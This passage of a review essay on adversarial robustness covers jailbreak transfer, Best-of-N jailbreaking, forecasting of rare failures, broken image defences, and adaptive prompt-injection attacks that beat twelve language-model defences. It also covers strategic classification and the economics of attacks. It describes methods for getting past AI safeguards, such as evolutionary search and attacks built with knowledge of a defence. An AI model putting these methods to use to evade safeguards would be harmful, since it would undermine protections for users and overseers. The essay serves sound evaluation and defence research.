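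Rando, Korevaar and colleagues found the same contrast on a smaller scale. Without an attack, LLaVA-1.6 gave harmful answers to 8.8% of requests. Images built on a version of Chameleon raised this rate by 1.2 percentage points, while the best text suffix raised it by 32.5 points. The text results were erratic, though, and another suffix built using more requests lowered the rate slightly. Neither kind of attack did much against a larger version of Chameleon.

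These failures need not conflict with Nie and colleagues' success against GPT, Claude and Gemini, because the goals were different. To get a false description, Nie and colleagues had to fool only the part of the system that recognises images. A jailbreak image also has to change how the language model responds to a harmful request. Encoders trained on similar pictures may share the patterns needed to produce a false description without sharing a way to change that response.

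### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues propose a general explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025). They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer to another model, while attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the two models' representations line up.

Suppose two networks always give the same answers, but one stores its evidence for "cat" in the first of two internal numbers and the other stores it in the second. A change to the input affects both networks' answers in the same way, but lowering the first internal number changes only the first network's answer.

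In the general version, a network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is a list of H internal numbers and w is the list of weights that turns them into an output. A second network stores the same numbers after a random rotation and adjusts its weights to compensate. If an attacker adds the most damaging internal change for the first network to the second one, the effect is on average a fraction of about

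√(2 / (πH))

of the original, and is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. With 4,096 internal numbers, the fraction is about 1.2%. The proof assumes that the two networks give identical answers, which separately trained networks do not. It therefore shows how an internal attack can fail to transfer in the most favourable case, but does not show that input attacks will transfer in practice.

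Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Perturbations of the pixels worked nearly as well on new classifiers as on the ones they were built for, while perturbations of the internal layers mostly did not transfer. The limits on perturbation size ranged from 0.25 to 1.0, far above the usual 8/255, so these results provide little evidence about changes too small to see.

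For language models, the researchers optimised 80 lists of numbers that enter the model directly in place of words. These seldom worked on other models, but the failures are harder to interpret because success on the original model also varied greatly from run to run. Text suffixes worked better on other models. The researchers built them on two vision-language models at a time and tested them without a picture on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model.

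Their account has to treat a picture as an internal change, even though the user supplies it as an input. The justification is that the language model learned from text and receives the picture only through a projector, which differs from system to system. The measurements support this. No two of the vision-language models they compared had similar representations just after the projector. When they skipped the projector and optimised the numbers entering the language model, the attacks did transfer.

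Internal attacks also transferred among 13 versions of one Llama model that had received different further training. The activations of these versions pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.9. Between independently developed models, the similarities were below 0.05, yet some of these models scored as high as 0.99 on a similarity measure that ignores rotation. Angell and colleagues' measure, which predicts the transfer of text jailbreaks, also ignores rotation. Perhaps text attacks transfer only if two models organise language similarly, while internal attacks also require the individual activation values to match.

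A newer result shows that jailbreak images can transfer without such a close match. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a single image that raised the rate of harmful answers from 41% to 71% on open models it was not built for, and from 20% to 32% on three small commercial models. So the earlier failures were partly due to the attack methods. Schaeffer and colleagues had allowed that transferable images might exist.

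### Circuitry or generalisation?

Another proposal, from the short online post *A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, is to classify attacks by what they exploit rather than by whether they use pictures or words. "Cognition attacks" exploit a model's particular circuitry, while "generalization attacks" exploit gaps in what its training specified. Optimised suffixes are cognition attacks. A user who says that someone will kill them unless they obtain instructions for a bomb is using a generalization attack, because training on ordinary questions may never have settled how the model should respond.

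The two kinds of failure should respond to different remedies. According to the post, more training data should steadily reduce failures of generalisation, but its effect on circuitry attacks is less clear. Rewording or filtering the input should disrupt many circuitry attacks but do little about the bomb threat, which keeps its meaning when rephrased.

Many attacks fit both descriptions. The post lists Base64 among the circuitry attacks, while Wei and colleagues attribute its success to safety training that did not extend to encoded text. Optimised suffixes suppress a refusal signal inside the model, which suggests a circuitry attack, yet Qi and colleagues made one such attack much less effective by training on 256 additional examples. Adversarial images also fit both descriptions. The fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are part of what a network computes, and the network learned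 them because its training objective did not rule them out.

Angell and colleagues argue that jailbreaks cannot be merely a failure of safety training to generalise, because how well they transfer between models depends on how the models represent even harmless text. Their imitation experiment supports this, since the imitator never saw the other model's answers to harmful requests. But the imitator did learn that model's general style of answering, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of representations. It seems better to ask of each attack both which computation it exploits and what training would have prevented it.

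### What the attacks can share

Image and text jailbreaks of the same model probably rely on some of the same internal mechanisms. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues tested Circuit Breakers, a defence that alters a model's internal representations and that its developers had trained only on text. When they applied it to Chameleon, the success rate of image attacks fell from about 70% to below 4%, and that of text attacks fell from 64% to 10%. A defence trained only on text would probably not have worked so well against image attacks if the two kinds of attack had nothing in common inside the model. The evidence is limited because the defence often made Chameleon produce gibberish. Schaeffer and colleagues list it as an open question whether image and text attacks use the same circuits.

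However, the inputs differ in how easily a filter can detect them. A filter can flag optimised suffixes because they are improbable text. Chameleon assigned the jailbreak images a higher probability than ordinary pictures, so the same kind of filter would have missed them.

The resemblance between a misled classifier and a jailbroken language model is more abstract. Both can perform well on typical inputs and fail on inputs that someone has searched for. This is a good reason to distrust tests that use only typical inputs, but it does not show that the two failures share a mechanism. A classifier has no refusals for an attack to suppress, and a role-play jailbreak does not depend on patterns too faint for people to see. Making an image encoder immune to every small perturbation would leave the language model that uses it just as open to role-play jailbreaks.

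## Why do static tests understate the danger?

A static test measures a system's average performance on inputs chosen in advance, but an attacker needs only one input that makes it fail. Salvatore and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Both figures are for the same weights and the same kind of images.

Static tests can miss the danger even if bad inputs are extremely rare. Suppose one in a million permitted versions of each image fools a classifier. A tester who tries one random version of each of 10,000 images has a 99% chance of finding no errors. The classifier's robust accuracy is still zero, because every image has some version that fools it. An attacker can use the gradient to find one.

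### Many tries at a small chance

Language models add an element of luck. They usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can get a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 5,000. A tester who makes only 100 attempts has a 90% chance of seeing none succeed. Even if 300 attempts all fail, the tester can only rule out a success rate above about 1%, at 95% confidence.

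In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent 159 harmful requests to leading models of the time, up to 10,000 times each, with small random changes to the characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once, without changes. It complied with 41% after 100 altered copies of each request and 78% after 10,000, when GPT-4o reached 89%. The attack doesn't use failed attempts to improve later ones, and a run of 100 tries on GPT-4o, which succeeded on half of the requests, cost $9.

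Part of the success was luck in the model's sampling. A prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time when it was sent again. The random changes also helped. With 500 tries per request, the altered copies succeeded on 24% of the requests on Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 3.5 times as many as sending the original repeatedly. These models are now two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones, but more tries still give an attacker more chances to succeed against any model whose answers vary.

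### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that an attack has the same chance of success on every request, which is rarely true. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 0.1% of the time on average. If every request has that success rate, 1,000 tries at each will succeed at least once on 63% of them. If instead a tenth of the requests have a rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of zero, the average is the same, but 1,000 tries at each will succeed on only 10%.

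Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this kind of variation in Hughes and colleagues' data. Each request followed the formula closely when they looked at it alone. The average over all requests rose much more slowly, roughly as a power law:

−log(success rate after k tries) ≈ a · k⁻ᵇ

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell from about 0.89 after 100 tries to 0.25 after 10,000, which is close to halving with each tenfold increase. The decline is slow because a minority of requests have a tiny chance of success on each try and keep failing long after the others have succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law appears only if the distribution of single-try success rates has a particular shape near zero. Llama 3 8B had no such minority. Every request eventually worked,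 and the average success rate rose faster than any power law.

Testers can estimate an attack's success rate after many tries by extrapolating from fewer. Hughes and colleagues fitted power laws to the first 1,000 tries and predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models on which attacks ended up with high success rates. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the success curve is not a clean power law, because its exponent grows slowly with the number of tries. A straight extrapolation from a small test would then understate what an attacker who keeps trying can achieve. Biroli's model, which has five fitted numbers, predicted the results of 10,000 tries from 100 or fewer. The tests covered open models with at most nine billion parameters, and most of the tests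 added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt instead of altering the text.

Differences between requests can also change which of two defences looks better. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, attacked a small open model, Gemma-2-9B, with 100 tries at each of 100 harmful tasks. A defence called SAGE, which asks the model to assess a request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of the tries. A separate classifier that screens requests stopped 95.6%. If every task had been equally vulnerable, the formula would predict at least one successful try on about 18 tasks with SAGE and about 99 with the classifier. The actual counts were 12 with SAGE and 10 with the classifier.

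The classifier's failures must have been concentrated in a few tasks, where the attacker succeeded repeatedly. SAGE failed less often, but its failures were more spread out across tasks. Zhang and colleagues trace part of SAGE's weakness to its design. The defended model generates its own safety verdict by the same random sampling it uses for answers, so the attacker gets a new verdict with every try. A screening program without this randomness gives the same prompt the same verdict however often the attacker sends it.

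Repeating an attack adds nothing if every try is identical. Zhang and colleagues found this mistake in their own experiment. One of their attacks always produced the same prompt for a given task, and they had switched off the target's random sampling, so a hundred tries gave the same result as one. They had to turn the sampling on and rerun everything. They now recommend counting the distinct responses the tries produce.

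The formula is valid only if attempts are independent. When attackers learn from their failures, each attempt is more likely to succeed than the one before, so the formula understates the risk.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Failures that a test misses can also appear without a determined attacker, because a test may contain a thousand queries while a popular model answers billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the failures that a small test misses. For each test query, they measured the probability of a harmful output instead of just recording whether one occurred. A query that the model refuses in every test may still have a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer.

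Jones and colleagues then looked at how this probability grows among the most dangerous queries. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. They found that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power law in n. For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in n. The worst query in 10,000 would then have an exponent of about −2.67, or a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 would have a probability of about 1.7%.

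The researchers tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, which is a wide margin. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated the worst case 72% of the time across the settings they tried, compared with 34% for theirs. They also found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure, because many small chances add up.

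The forecasts cover up to a thousand times as many queries as the test, which is still far short of billions. They also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test contained. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model, so the method corrects for the size of a test but not for new kinds of attack that the test never included.

### How ordinary errors relate to the worst case

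Average performance is not useless as a guide to the worst case, provided that the tester averages over the right inputs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that a classifier that makes errors in random noise must be expected to have adversarial examples too. For a linear classifier, the connection is exact:

distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(error rate in noise)

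Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value, and Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ at 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, from the original image. A typical noisy version of a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, from the original, which is more than 20 times as far.

Nearly all of the noise's length lies in directions that don't bring the image closer to the boundary, which is also why random noise had so little effect on the linear cat classifier.

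Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For each image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to the formula's prediction. They also cite a theorem that, for any classifier, at least half of the images that already contain noise must have an error within the distance the formula gives.

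On this view, a network can do very well on a clean test and still fail badly under attack because it makes many errors on images close to the clean ones, which the test leaves out. Training on noisy images made networks somewhat more robust to attack, and adversarial training made them better at handling noise.

The connection between errors in noise and adversarial vulnerability has exceptions. Ford and colleagues report that Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied an artificial visual task with a known boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors clustered near that boundary, on images that also seemed harder for people, but adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. The ordinary errors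 alone would have suggested that only borderline cases were at risk.

Testing a defence on noisy images is still an easy way to check it. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet classifiers, including image compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy on noisy images. Other researchers had already shown that none of them stopped attacks either.

### The record of image defences

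Much of that evidence came from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference. All nine were supposed to resist attackers with white-box access, but none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks that follow the gradient, such as PGD, then fail, which makes the defence look robust. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

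One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up in steps, like the column of a thermometer. A slight change to a colour usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so the gradient is useless to an attacker. The developers' own attack left a CIFAR-10 network with 50% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues passed each image through the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were smooth, and accuracy fell to 0%. The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The better attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone.

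Another defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers had considered an attack that took many of these random choices into account, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over a sample of the choices. The classifier had kept 32.8% accuracy in the developers' strongest test, but its accuracy fell to 0% under the new attack.

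The two defences that did not depend on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Their developers had tested them with strong attacks and reported modest robustness, which Athalye and colleagues could not reduce.

The paper lists several signs that an attack failed for some reason other than the model's robustness. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, an attacker without the weights may do better than one who has them, or random guessing may find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. Another sign is that the success rate doesn't rise as the attacker is allowed to change the image more. The rate should reach 100% when there is no limit, since the attacker can then replace the image altogether.

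In response to this criticism, developers went from testing almost none of their new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017 to testing a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then picked 13 recent defences from leading conferences, chosen to cover a variety of ideas, and got past all of them. Most were no more robust than an undefended network.

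Tramèr and colleagues did not need new techniques to break the defences. Many developers had tested their defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had attacked only part of the system, or had chosen a goal for the attack that could be met without causing a misclassification. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, because no single attack would have worked on all 13 defences.

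The 13 defences are not a random sample, so the results do not show that every defence fails. But the researchers chose them before knowing how the attacks would turn out, and reported all the results.

### Twelve defences for language models

Developers of language-model defences went back to testing them against fixed sets of known attacks. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* described attacks on 12 such defences. Developers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the 12, but the paper's adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

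The attacks share a loop in which the attacker proposes some text, scores the system's response, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. They differ in who or what does the revising:

- In the gradient attack, the model's own gradient suggests which tokens to replace. The researchers used this against only one defence because such attacks are still unreliable on text.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training writes attempts, and further training rewards it for the ones that score well.
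- In the evolutionary search, another language model rewrites the best attempts so far, using up to 800 queries for each scenario.
- In the contest, people wrote the attacks themselves.

The table gives attack success rates for prompt injections against an AI assistant with tools such as email. The fixed attack is one standard template, and the adaptive attack is the evolutionary search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
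|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Against both, the fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% to 4% of the time on an open model trained to resist injections, but the adaptive search succeeded 99% of the time. The next four defences are separate detectors that flag suspicious text.

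The GPT-5 Mini columns are the clearest evidence against static tests. The fixed attack never worked, even with no defence, so the results could not show which defences were useful. Under the adaptive search, the success rate ranged from 47% to 81%. Static tests can also rank defences in the wrong order. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) found that, on one model, static and adaptive tests ranked two defences differently.

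Training on known attacks did not solve the problem. Circuit Breakers, the defence that worked so well on Chameleon, failed in every case against the reinforcement-learning attack on a standard set of harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues had already broken a model with this defence on 52% of requests, using only random variation.

Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker but often isn't essential. The defence MELON runs the assistant a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless dummy task. If both runs take the same action, MELON attributes the action to planted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time without any details of MELON. With a full description, it found attacks that triggered the action only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

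More than 500 people entered the contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes for injections, and together they beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that the evolutionary search also attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, since many of them worked on each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three people who tried all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

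The contest is also a real example of how attackers can succeed by trying many times, even when each attempt has a small chance of working. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any one of the six models, but contestants still found 69 attacks that worked.

### Errors by automated judges

All of these rates depend on judging whether an attack has worked. Researchers who collect thousands of answers usually leave this to a language model, and its errors add up over repeated tries. Suppose the judge wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful. Over 10,000 tries it will make about ten such errors, so even a perfectly safe model will almost certainly appear broken.

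Hughes and colleagues read every answer their judge had flagged. The attack on a request stopped as soon as the judge flagged an answer as successful, so a false positive ended it too early. As a result, the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at high numbers of tries, which made the two models look as if they had reached a limit.

Judges can disagree badly. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, a general language model, with a classifier built to detect harmful content. On requests disguised as computer code, the two differed by up to 40 percentage points, and neither was consistently higher. The classifier tended to react to harmful intent in the request even when the answer was harmless.

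A judge may also count answers of very different seriousness as the same. When Zhang and colleagues attacked Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE in place, their judge counted the attack as successful on 67 of the 100 tasks, but only 24 of them had any answer with specific details of practical use. The higher figure fairly measures whether the safeguard held, while the lower one is closer to the harm an attacker could do.

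An attack that learns from a judge's scores can exploit the judge instead of the target. In one test from *The Attacker Moves Second*, the aim was to make a model output a particular phrase. The attacking model earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it but gave no evidence about the defence. The researchers checked all their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases. The contest's automatic checks looked at what the assistant had done, but even these were sometimes wrong, and human judges had to settle appeals.

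### What a sound evaluation requires

An evaluator should first state the threat model and then attack the finished defence with full knowledge of how it works. If the developers change the defence in response, the evaluator has to start the attack again. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the held-out test set in ordinary machine learning, which loses its value once a developer has tuned the system on it.

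The evaluator should also count an input as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 40 out of 100 and another fools it on images 41 to 80. Accuracy is 60% under each attack, so the average is also 60%, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each image reduces it to 20%. For language models, the evaluator should likewise report how many requests make the model fail at least once in a given number of tries, alongside the average failure rate for a single try.

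Both people and programs should try to break a defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* recommends that developers attack their own defence by hand, since they often know its weak points best, and that they make it easy for outsiders to do the same. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red have improved since then, but evaluators can still use people alongside them. Someone also has to read a sample of the answers. The evaluator should also report how the defence affects harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything would pass any test that only measures resistance to attacks.

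Passing such an evaluation still proves little by itself, because a better attack may exist.

### Are such powerful attackers realistic?

Real attackers have limited time, money and knowledge of the defence, but Athalye and colleagues argue that a test is meaningless if it limits the attacker's computing power. A defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. *The Attacker Moves Second* makes an exception for cryptography, where breaking a system would take more computing power than anyone has, but not for a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break in a day.

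This reply is right about whether a defence works in principle, but it doesn't settle how much protection the defence gives in practice. A safeguard that takes an expert a week to beat will stop most people, and *The Attacker Moves Second* accepts that detectors can block unsophisticated attacks. The objection is strongest where nobody is attacking. Jones and colleagues point out that a search for the worst input can turn up failures too rare ever to occur in normal use, so a forecast from typical queries is the better guide to accidents.

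The published deliberate attacks did not require enormous resources. When the evolutionary search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. Against the detectors, it had the unusual advantage of seeing their confidence scores. The contestants also succeeded, with less information. They could watch the assistant's steps but did not know whether they faced a defence.

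Evaluators can answer much of the objection by publishing the whole curve of attack success rate against number of tries. Developers can then check the rate at the number of tries they expect, such as ten for casual misuse or 10,000 for a determined group.

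## What changes when someone profits from the failure?

An error rate on a random sample is a good forecast only if later inputs come from the same mix. Suppose a spam filter catches every kind of spam except one, which makes up 1% of the spam in its test set, so it misses 1% of spam in the test. Once spammers discover which kind gets through, they can send only that kind, and the filter will miss all the spam they send.

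A strategic actor is a person, firm or program that chooses its inputs to get an output that benefits it. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who learn that large transactions attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones. A bank's past records then no longer represent the fraud it faces. Some learning methods can adapt to data that change over time, as fashions or prices do, but here the data change in response to the classifier.

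### A game between a spam filter and a spammer

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game. Their filter, of a type called naive Bayes, gives each word a score based on how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate email. It blocks a message if the total is too high. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the total below the limit, and makes them only if

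cost of the changes < gain from getting the message through

In the experiments, getting a message through was worth 20 units to the spammer. Adding or replacing a word cost one unit, so the spammer could afford about 20 changes. In another version, the spammer paid for added words by the letter. The test collection had 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many of the 481 each filter missed:

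| What the spammer could do | Standard filter | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | – |
| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, paying by the letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

For each incoming message, the adversary-aware filter estimates which spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. It also stopped blocking the two legitimate messages that the standard filter had blocked by mistake, at least when the spammer could only add words. A spammer would have disguised a message that looked so much like spam, so one that still does is more likely to be legitimate.

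This recovery depends on strong assumptions: the spammer knows every score in the filter, each side knows the other's costs and gains, and the spammer believes that the filter's owner has not noticed the attack. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, their strategies never stabilized. The filter learned to treat the words the spammer added as signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them. After the next round of training, the filter treated those words as innocent again, and the spammer went back to using them.

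### The cost of finding a way past

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker can send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. The attacker also knows roughly which features matter, and starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. They measured how exposed a classifier is by its minimal adversarial cost:

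minimal adversarial cost = min of a(x) over every x that the classifier accepts

Here a(x) is what the attacker loses by using x instead of the ideal input. For a spammer, the ideal input is the best sales pitch, and a(x) can be the number of words by which x differs from it.

To get past a spam filter, an attacker can start with a legitimate message and change it step by step towards the sales pitch. Each step either removes one difference between the message and the pitch or replaces two differences with one, and the attacker keeps the step only if the filter still accepts the message. For filters that add up word scores, Lowd and Meek proved that the final message has at most twice as many differences from the pitch as the minimum needed to pass the filter.

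They tested the attack on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. In 16% to 28% of runs, depending on the filter, the attack never found a starting point. In the others, it did better than the proof guarantees. The final message was within 17% of the minimum cost more than half the time, and never more than 50% above it.

The results also show a trade-off between making fewer queries and changing fewer words. Against the naive Bayes filter, an attacker with a list of 23,000 dictionary words typically needed 261,000 queries and changed 23 words. With a list of only 1,000 common words, the attacker typically needed 25,000 queries but changed 34 words. A spammer sending one small mailing would do better to stop early, while one planning millions of messages has reason to keep searching.

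### Strategic classification

Job applicants, borrowers and students also adjust the information a classifier receives, usually without breaking any rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a finding that the number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school. If a school used this number for admissions, parents could improve their child's chances by filling an attic with unread books.

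In their model, the school publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x then picks new features x′:

x′ = arg max over z of [ f(z) − c(x, z) ]

The function c(x, z) is the cost of changing x into z. Going from rejection (−1) to acceptance (+1) is a gain of 2, so a rejected person changes x only if they can reach an accepted z at a cost of less than 2.

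Suppose the school wants households that have at least 100 books, admission is worth 2 to a household, and each extra book costs 0.04. A household with 60 books can buy 40 more for 1.6 and gain 0.4 overall. A household with 40 books would have to spend 2.4, which is more than admission is worth, so it buys nothing. The published cutoff of 100 therefore admits every household that started with more than 50.

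The school can correct for this by raising the cutoff to 150. A household that starts with 99 books would then have to buy 51 for 2.04, so it doesn't buy them. But a household with 120 books, which the school already wanted to admit, has to spend 1.2 on books it does not need. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) studies this burden on qualified people, and points out that one group may find it easier to game a classifier than another.

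Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal classifier when the cost is separable, which roughly means that each state is assigned a number and moving to another state costs the increase in that number, if any. With arbitrary costs, even coming close to the best classifier can be computationally intractable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because they make moving between any two states free in at least one direction. That is reasonable for books, which cost nothing to throw away. It makes less sense for two job applicants, one with good grades and one who speaks fluent Japanese, since neither could gain the other's qualification for free.

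A rough estimate of the costs of gaming may be enough in practice. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam, and deliberately gave it the wrong cost function. The method still did better than a standard classifier once spammers gamed the system even slightly.

Hardt and colleagues assume that people see the classifier. They argue that secrecy is unreliable because details leak and outsiders can work out much of the rule from its decisions, as Lowd and Meek's attacker does. Most later work keeps this assumption. According to *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), it also typically assumes that everyone has the same costs and that the classifier's designer knows them. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) instead studies a designer who knows neither people's costs nor their original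 features. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions the assumption that people respond with perfect rationality.

### When deployment changes the data

Perdomo and colleagues described a more general problem in 2020, which they called performative prediction. A prediction about people can change what they do, whether or not anyone is trying to cheat. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that this is sometimes the purpose, as when a doctor predicts an illness in order to prevent it.

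Let D(θ) be the data that appear after someone deploys a model θ. Ordinary training finds the best model for a fixed set of data. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces:

θ* = arg min over θ of the average loss of θ on D(θ*)

For example, suppose a lender publishes a prediction m of its applicants' average credit score, and the applicants respond so that the average becomes 300 + 0.5m. If the lender predicts 500, the average becomes 550. Retraining on the new data gives a prediction of 550, which produces an average of 575. Further rounds approach 600, where the prediction and the outcome agree. If the applicants instead responded so that the average became 1,200 − m, retraining would alternate between 500 and 700 forever, much as the repeated spam game did.

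Perdomo and colleagues worked out conditions under which retraining settles down. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that their theory assumes people's responses change smoothly with the model, and does not model what each person wants. Strategic classification is a special case. These are the assumptions each model makes about knowledge:

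| Model | People who choose the inputs | Owner of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Know the filter and both sides' costs and gains | Knows the spammer's costs and gains |
| Lowd and Meek | See only decisions, but can send queries and guess the features | Does not respond |
| Hardt and colleagues | Know the published classifier and their own costs | Knows the costs and has labelled examples |
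| Perdomo and colleagues | May know anything, as long as their response is smooth | Sees the new data after each deployment |

### Gaming and improvement

People who respond to a classifier do not always make it less accurate. A student who studies to pass an exam changes the result and also learns the subject. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, draw the line by asking what happens to the true outcome Y, such as a programmer's skill:

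improvement = average Y after people respond − average Y before

If the classifier's prediction rises and Y does not, people are gaming it.

A company might favour job applicants who contribute to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, the policy improves the applicants. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise an applicant's score without raising their skill. The company's records could look the same in both cases, so it needs to find out whether contributing improves skill. Miller and colleagues proved that designing a classifier to encourage improvement is in general as hard as discovering causal relationships like this one.

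A measure that does not cause the outcome can still encourage improvement if honest effort is the easiest way to raise the measure. For example, a coding test does not create skill, but an applicant may find it easier to study than to cheat.

Adversarial examples and jailbreaks are almost entirely gaming, in that they change the system's output without changing what the right output would be. A photo of a panda still shows a panda after faint noise makes a classifier label it a gibbon, and the answer to a harmful request is still harmful when the request is reworded. The system's owner therefore gets no benefit from these manipulations to offset the errors.

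### An attacker's break-even point

Lowd and Meek's attacker pays once to find an attack and again each time it is used. An attack is profitable if

uses × (success rate × value − cost per use) > cost of finding the attack

Value here means what one success is worth to the attacker. As a hypothetical example, if an attack succeeds 75% of the time, each success is worth $2 and each use costs $0.50, the attacker makes an average of 0.75 × $2 − $0.50 = $1 per use. A search that cost $300 would then pay for itself after 300 uses, and one that cost $14,000 after 14,000.

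The profit per use matters more than the cost of the search, because enough uses can repay any search, but only if the average use makes a profit. Cutting the success rate from 75% to 50% halves the profit to $0.50 per use, so the attacker needs 600 uses to recover the $300 spent on the search. Cutting it to 25% reduces the profit to zero, and the attacker never recovers the $300.

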